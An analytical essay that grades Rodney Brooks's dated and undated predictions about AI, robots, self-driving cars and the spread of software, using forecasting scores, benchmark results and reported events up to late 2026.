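Brooks was harder on himself over his prediction of a conversational agent that "carries long term context" and does not easily fall into repeated patterns. He expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023 and deployed systems in 2025. In January 2024 he thought half of this had happened. People could talk aloud to ChatGPT and it did not sound canned, but it remembered nothing beyond the text of the current conversation. In January 2026 he graded the prediction too optimistic. He wrote that LLMs would need a separate mechanism, some form of memory for past episodes and probably continuous updating of the model.

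A simple version of that mechanism was already on sale. In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations, and Anthropic and Google gave Claude and Gemini similar features later that year. The software saves notes or searches old chats, and adds the relevant passages to the text that the model reads. The model does not change, so this is less than Brooks had in mind. But in the 2018 row he did not specify how the memory should work, or require an agent that "talks like it understands the flow of human worlds", which he mentioned when he marked it as failed.

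2025 looks about right under the original wording. The part about repeated patterns is open to doubt, since regular users soon learn to recognise a chatbot's favourite phrases. If Brooks graded this wrongly, he lost a point by it, which is evidence against the idea that he always grades in his own favour. He seems to be strict about what AI systems have achieved, whether or not it helps his score.

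### Hands, homes and doorsteps

Robotics is Brooks's own trade, and here reality has been slower than his dates.

| Robot | Dates given in 2018 | Brooks's assessment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous hands, generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Open. Suction grippers are much better, fingered hands have improved very slowly |
| Gets around almost any US home | Demonstration NET 2026, expensive product NET 2030, affordable product NET 2035 | No demonstration yet |
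| Helps elderly people physically with several tasks | NET 2028 | Graded early as correct |
| Takes a parcel from the vehicle to inside the front door | Demonstration NET 2025, in service NET 2028 | No demonstration yet. Service date graded early as correct |

In grading the row about homes, Brooks does not count small four-legged robots, which can already scramble over a fair amount of mess, because their fast-moving legs make them unsafe around children and they can do no useful work. In *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a Hacker News thread started by calvinfo (2026), the commenter bhelkey objected that the 2018 row mentions neither children nor useful work. Another commenter replied that these robots don't navigate around clutter but charge through it. bhelkey is right about the wording, but the reply probably justifies the grade, because the row requires a robot that can handle the steps,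 clutter and narrow gaps of "just about any US home", and neither commenter named one that had done so.

Brooks's later writing suggests why he was too hopeful. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* puts the time from a new research idea to a solid laboratory demonstration at ten to twenty years. His third law of robotics, from 2024, adds at least another ten years of steady improvement before a robot is reliable enough to sell. The 2018 table allowed as little as four years between a home robot's first demonstration and an expensive product, and three for the delivery robot, both far short of the ten-year minimum in his later rule.

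In July 2026 Brooks wrote that the two product dates for home robots are "in real danger", because nobody has demonstrated one. But a delay cannot make a NET ("no earlier than") date wrong. He evidently also treats these dates as rough guesses at when the technology will arrive, which is the only sense in which a NET date can be "too optimistic". So when a technology is late, his prediction is correct under the official rules, and he admits only that it was a little optimistic as a guess.

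### What is a green grade worth?

Of the 53 dates, 36 are NET and six are NIML, so about four in five are right by default unless the event happens too early. Readers can easily miss this. Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions, Makes New Ones on Crypto, Metaverse, Robots* (2023) listed three spaceflight predictions and reported that "all those deadlines have passed, making the predictions accurate". The dates were all NET, and one of the three events, a private trip around the Moon, never took place.

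The other 11 dates can be proved wrong by delay, and nine of them have been settled. By his own account, Brooks got six right and was too optimistic about the other three: the conversational agent, a second US company launching people into orbit by 2022, and weekly tourist flights to the edge of space by 2026. One of the six successes was hardly a forecast, because its deadline was 2017 and the post was dated 1 January 2018. Six out of nine is respectable, but much less impressive than the long column of green on his scorecard.

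Brooks also gives no probabilities, so a reader cannot tell how sure he was. The usual score for a probability forecast is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better. Suppose that in 2018 a sceptic and a car company had each assigned probabilities to the same two events, neither of which happened.

| Invented event | Sceptic says | Company says | Sceptic's score | Company's score |
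|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colony on Mars by 2020 | 1% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Robotaxis in most big cities by 2021 | 10% | 80% | 0.01 | 0.64 |

On Brooks's scorecard both would be green and would count the same. The sceptic's Brier score was no better than the company's on Mars, where everyone agreed, but was much better on robotaxis. The sceptic also took a risk, since if the robotaxis had arrived, the sceptic would have scored 0.81 and the company 0.04. The same arithmetic applies to Brooks's misses. "NET 2032" could mean that he gave the stop-anywhere robotaxi a 10 per cent chance of arriving before 2032, or a 40 per cent chance. An early arrival would give him a penalty of 0.81 in the first case and 0.36 in the second.

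A forecast's boldness depends on how far it departs from what others expected. A commenter, rexreed, complained in *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* that many of the predictions were "fairly obvious", and that anybody could safely say flying cars would not be in wide use before 2025. Another, Denzel, replied that Brooks's dates were counter-predictions to executives' confident claims.

Since at least January 2021, Brooks has tracked those claims by republishing a list of forecasts for fully self-driving vehicles, copied from a web page in March 2017 and covering carmakers, parts suppliers and ride services. In January 2026 he reported that 18 of the 20 forecasts had fallen due and that none had come true, even late. His totals are slightly inconsistent, since he counted 21 forecasts in 2021 and his figures for January 2024 add up to 23. His strict definition of driverless also makes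 the forecasts more likely to fail. But Ford and Uber would have failed under a looser definition too. Ford had aimed for 2021 and then closed its joint venture with Volkswagen, and Uber gave away its self-driving division along with $400 million in cash.

This is a good defence of the near-term car dates. In 2018, "NET 2021" for the first robotaxi service contradicted people who were spending billions on the assumption that it would come sooner. The defence is much weaker for the NIML dates on hyperloops or flying cars. Executives with shares to sell are also easy to beat, and a comparison with independent forecasters would be a better test of Brooks's skill.

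Several commenters also wanted an outside judge. One of them, qznc, suggested public forecasting sites such as Metaculus, where people state probabilities and the site decides the outcome. In calvinfo's 2026 thread, bhelkey accused Brooks of "heavy handed rules lawyering" over Waymo and cited reports to the state of California that showed about 10,000 miles per disengagement. Someone who claimed to have worked on such systems replied that a disengagement means a return to full manual control and does not include remote help. After looking into it, bhelkey agreed that a car needing help every 10 to 20 minutes would not be Level 4. Part of the dispute was therefore about facts that the companies keep secret, which no scoring method could have settled.

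With an outside judge, somebody would have had to decide in 2018 whether remote advice was allowed, and the answer would have applied to every robotaxi row. A public site would also have kept the dates from changing. The first robotaxi service is listed as NET 2022 in the January 2021 scorecard and NET 2021 in later ones, although Brooks says he has never changed the original columns. This is probably a copying error, and it doesn't affect any grade.

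## How have Brooks's statements about language models held up?

Brooks admits that he did not foresee large language models in 2018, so his dated tables do not include his views on them. He gives those views, mostly without dates, in various blog posts from January 2023 onwards. His claims about what the models can do have held up much worse than his claims about how quickly people will adopt them.

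### From "a niche" to "success after success"

Brooks published his January 2023 scorecard when ChatGPT was a month old. In one of its undated forecasts, he wrote that LLMs "may find a niche" but are no foundation for general intelligence, and that their novelty would wear off as people struggled to build real products with them. He also compared ChatGPT to a "dream generator", since dreams sometimes hold an insight and sometimes make no sense. He seems not to have studied it closely by then, because in March he wrote under the same post that he now knew "enough to address GPTs" (generative pre-trained transformers, the type of LLM behind ChatGPT).

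Large language models (LLMs) are no longer a niche technology. More than a billion people now use AI, mostly LLM chatbots. By January 2024, Brooks was counting LLMs as the "next big thing" he had predicted in 2018.

In the essay that followed in March 2023, Brooks wrote that "GPT-n cannot reason, and it has no model of the world". He said a GPT only tracks how words go together in a vast quantity of text. In one of his examples, someone asked ChatGPT whether a smaller car would help when a table would not fit into a car, and it answered yes. He also called GPTs auto-completers that produce variations on familiar themes, and said that however large they grew, anything original would have to come from "some other sort of engine" attached to them.

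In January 2024, Brooks warned that another AI winter, a collapse of interest and funding, might be "just around the corner", the Los Angeles Times reported. Two years later, no such winter had come, and he called the current hype the craziest he had seen in fifty years.

Brooks's January 2025 scorecard lists things that AI was "not on the verge of", including revolutionizing medicine, ending coding as a job, and replacing scientists, the world's drivers, or people in physical jobs. He wrote that tasks might shift but the jobs would stay. That spring he predicted that in the decade to 2036, what matters for LLMs will be the mechanisms that constrain them and the ability to explain which data led to which outputs.

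The latest post, from 8 November 2026, is milder. In *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*, Brooks (2026) credits neural networks and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) with "tremendous success after success". He says nobody knows how far they can go or when they will run out of steam. He compares them to steam power, which began by pumping water out of mines in 1712, went on to drive factories, trains, ships and power stations, and stopped producing major new uses around 1900.

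The comparison with steam supports his advice to start work on successors early. But it is an odd comparison for a sceptic to make, because a prediction in 1750 that steam was finished would have been wrong for 150 years. His "we do not know" is also hard to reconcile with his unqualified "cannot" in 2023.

### Can language models reason?

Current chatbots do not recommend a smaller car for a large table, but that is weak evidence. Developers can train a model on the examples critics publish, so problems nobody has solved are a better test.

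On 20 November 2026, twelve days after Brooks's steam post, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. Armstrong and Sotala had used the hypothesis in 2012 as their example of a problem that needs insight. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a proof-checking language. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certified it as correct the next day.

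Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). So the proof doesn't establish that Claude would have found the right approach without an expert, but it does show that an LLM can reason, in any sense of the word that doesn't exclude machines from the start. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that an LLM gives "something that sounds like an answer", but a proof that only sounds right would not pass Lean's checks.

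Originality is harder to judge because it depends on who had the idea. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026).

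A defender of Brooks could reply that today's systems are no longer plain GPTs. Developers also train them with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to right answers. They also let the models use tools such as Lean. These additions may be the "other engine".

This argument has some merit. Brooks said in advance that predicting the next word would not be enough, and nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis with a model trained only to do that. An LLM working with Lean is also arguably "neuro-symbolic" AI, which combines neural networks with programs that follow explicit rules. In January 2023 Brooks expected that combination to bring short-term progress, though not to last.

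But reinforcement learning adjusts the same network, which still writes one word at a time afterwards, so it is not a separate engine. Lean checks steps but does not propose the argument. The new ideas in the proof must therefore have come mainly from Alpöge and from the network, the part that Brooks said would never be original. Brooks also never described the other engine, so a defender can credit it with any success.

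### How much paid work can they do?

A proof is still a performance in Brooks's sense, and a system could excel at mathematics and do poorly at everything else. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tests breadth better. It uses freelance projects that professionals had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. An AI agent receives the client's instructions and files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's. The score is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

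The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025. Thirteen months later Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent at high effort, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 per cent.

These projects vary too much for a narrow trick to explain the rise, but the best agent still falls short on nearly six in ten of them. The index also leaves out work that involves talking with a client or belonging to a team, which is a large part of most jobs. Brooks's January 2025 statement that AI was not about to eliminate white-collar jobs has been right for the two years since, though the margin is now much smaller than when he made it.

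### The nine predictions to 2030

The March 2023 essay ends with nine predictions for the years to 2030. Three are too vague to grade: that people will build surprising things nobody has yet talked about, that there will be "incredible" amounts of deliberate misinformation, and that there will be new categories of pornography. The other six can be graded provisionally.

| Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
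|---|---|
| Wikipedia becomes the standard authority on just about everything | No sign of it. Wikipedia still tells its editors not to cite it as a source |
| Reliable GPT applications need tight boxing in, which severely limits their creativity | Half right |
| Creative applications still go badly wrong at times, and often "arguably" steal from artists | Right, though "arguably" made it safe |
| No viable robotics application uses the serious power of GPTs in a meaningful way | Holding |
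| It becomes easier to build software that closely resembles existing software | Right |
| Confusion over copyright in code leads to growth in firms that certify it | Right about the confusion. The growth in such firms is hard to judge |

Brooks's prediction about software has held up best. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...* (404 Media, October 2026) reports that mostly functional AI-written clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office products have appeared, and that their copyright status is unclear.

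Brooks was right that companies would have to surround LLMs with limits and checks, but he wrongly assumed that tight constraints make a model less creative. Claude did highly creative work in Lean, a proof checker that is about as strict a constraint as anyone could build. A checker restricts which results are accepted while leaving the model free to try anything.

The same point weakens his forecast for the decade to 2036. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that more training doesn't necessarily make things better and that "Boxing things in does." Yet Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as Opus 5.5 on the Remote Labor Index, and most of that gap presumably comes from a more capable model, since guard rails don't give a model the ability to design a building. Boxing in may still determine which products people can trust.

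Brooks counts the links that Google's Gemini gives as a start on explaining which data led to which outputs. Readers can use a link to check a statement, but not to find out which training data produced it, so that part of the forecast has hardly begun to come true. Meanwhile, companies have sold LLMs without such explanations to a very large number of people.

### Language models in robots

Brooks argued in 2023 that a GPT could not usefully direct a robot, because it has no way to connect words with the physical world. He said a robot taking orders from one would be like a person listening to Klingon, the invented language from Star Trek, who could hear only the sounds. A commenter replied that models combining language with vision would solve both driving and manipulation.

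Engineers have since built such models. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and a written or spoken instruction, and outputs the robot's movements. Developers train it on human demonstrations as well as text and pictures. This partly answers the Klingon objection, because the model learns to connect the word "cup" with the sight of cups and the motions of picking them up.

The results are still poor outside the laboratory. *MIT Technology Review Reports Humanoid Robot Hype Outpaces Lab Reality* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of the magazine's October report, describes robots that can do complex tasks they have seen before but are highly likely to fail at anything else. The most promising exception came from Physical Intelligence, whose π0.7 model nearly loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer without training on that task. The company later found small amounts of relevant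 training data, so the model may have generalised less than it seemed to.

Robots in paid use do much simpler work. According to Newsroom America, Agility Robotics' robots move bins, and the $20,000 Neo home robot still needs a remote operator for most tasks. Jonathan Hurst of Agility expects it to take ten years before robots do useful work in homes. His caution is more credible because Agility sells robots.

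Outsiders can check little of this. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, points out that the public has no robot equivalent of ChatGPT to try, and that a demonstration video may show the one success in a hundred attempts. Brooks's prediction has held for almost four of the seven years it covers. It is also his least hedged prediction about LLMs, so he deserves more credit for it than for most of the others.

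Brooks's explanation of the problem has changed. In 2023 he said that GPTs did not understand words. By January 2026 he was objecting that developers train robots as if they were characters in a video game and ignore the forces and inertia of real bodies. The newer objection fits the evidence better, because today's robots seem to fail much more often at handling objects than at understanding instructions.

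### How fast does software spread?

In August 2026 Brooks described four time scales that people confuse: research, then hype, then deployment at scale, and finally reshaping the economy. Hype can build up in months. His example is the advertising on San Francisco's buses, where none of the ads were for AI agents in mid-2025 but nearly all the AI ads were a year later. He says software typically takes 20 years or more to deploy at scale, even though copies cost nothing, because businesses are slow to change how they work. Reshaping the economy takes longest. According to Brooks, electrification, shipping containers and other technologies that did so each needed over 50 years of continuous use at scale.

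Brooks's main software example is Linux, the free operating system that dates from 1991 and that Microsoft adopted only in 2012. Judging by Microsoft makes adoption look slower than it was, because Microsoft sold a competing product and had good reason to resist Linux. Linux was running a large share of the world's web servers years before 2012.

If scale means number of users, LLMs are already a counterexample to Brooks's 20-year rule. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and AI passed a billion users within four years. These users already had phones and browsers and did not have to reorganise anything, so Brooks's explanation for the delay did not apply to them.

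Businesses are the fairer test of Brooks's rule. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, and the share is rising gradually, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60 per cent. If all of the growth across US businesses came after ChatGPT's release, the overall share has risen by about six percentage points a year. At that rate, it would reach three-quarters about 12 years after the release, which is faster than Brooks's rule implies. But a business can count as a user without having changed much, and Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that only 16 per cent of US employees use AI daily.

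The best evidence for Brooks is in McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026). The share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37 per cent, although the models had improved greatly. The question would not detect a small effect growing into a large one at the same company, and the survey came before the autumn's strongest models. Still, if better models quickly produced better business results, the share should have risen.

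The 20-year rule could fail for businesses too, because this software can do some of the work of adopting it. A firm that once needed years of programmers' time to rebuild its systems can now give much of the job to coding agents. But the agents can't make a cautious manager want the change, and Brooks names that reluctance as one cause of delay.

AI has advanced further into programming than into any other profession. In January 2026 Brooks contrasted the new coding assistants with ChatGPT, which had invented nonexistent functions when he first used it. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, but they still employ programmers. Brooks had said in January 2025 that the end of coding was not near. He was wrong if "coding" means typing out programs, but he has been right so far if it means being responsible for software that works.

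Students seem to be less confident. *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Business Standard, October 2026) reports that undergraduate enrolment in US computing programmes fell by more than 12 per cent in autumn 2026 and by 18 per cent over two years. Press reports link the fall to AI and the loss of entry-level jobs. Enrolment reflects what 18-year-olds expect rather than how many jobs there are, and they could be as mistaken as the people who stopped recommending radiology in 2016.

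### Has AI surpassed human intelligence?

Whether AI has surpassed human intelligence, which the 2021 essay's subtitle ruled out "anytime soon", depends on what "surpass" means.

If surpassing human intelligence means doing original intellectual work that the best human specialists could not do, the prediction in the essay's subtitle has failed, or very nearly. Mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years before one of them, Alpöge, did so with Claude. The only defence left is that Alpöge guided the work, and by his own account he was well behind by the end. Surpassing human intelligence cannot just mean beating people at one difficult thing, because computers had already done that at chess in 1997.

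A broader standard is whether AI can do most of the work that people do on computers at least as well as a skilled professional. AI had not met this standard by December 2026, since the top score on the Remote Labor Index was 41.3 per cent and the index leaves out some of the hardest parts of a job. By this standard, the subtitle was right for five years, which is too long to count as "soon" in this field. But the top score had risen nearly 39 points in 13 months, so it would be surprising if the subtitle stayed right for ten years.

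The strictest standard includes everything people do with their bodies, such as finding their way round a strange house or helping someone out of bed. The subtitle still holds by that standard, and probably will well into the 2030s. Brooks can reasonably claim this reading, because he has spent forty years working on intelligence in machines with bodies. In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, he also treats cheap white-collar labour and cheap blue-collar labour as separate promises. The 2021 subtitle didn't distinguish between them, and few of its readers would have guessed that physical work such as housework would turn out to be the difficult part.
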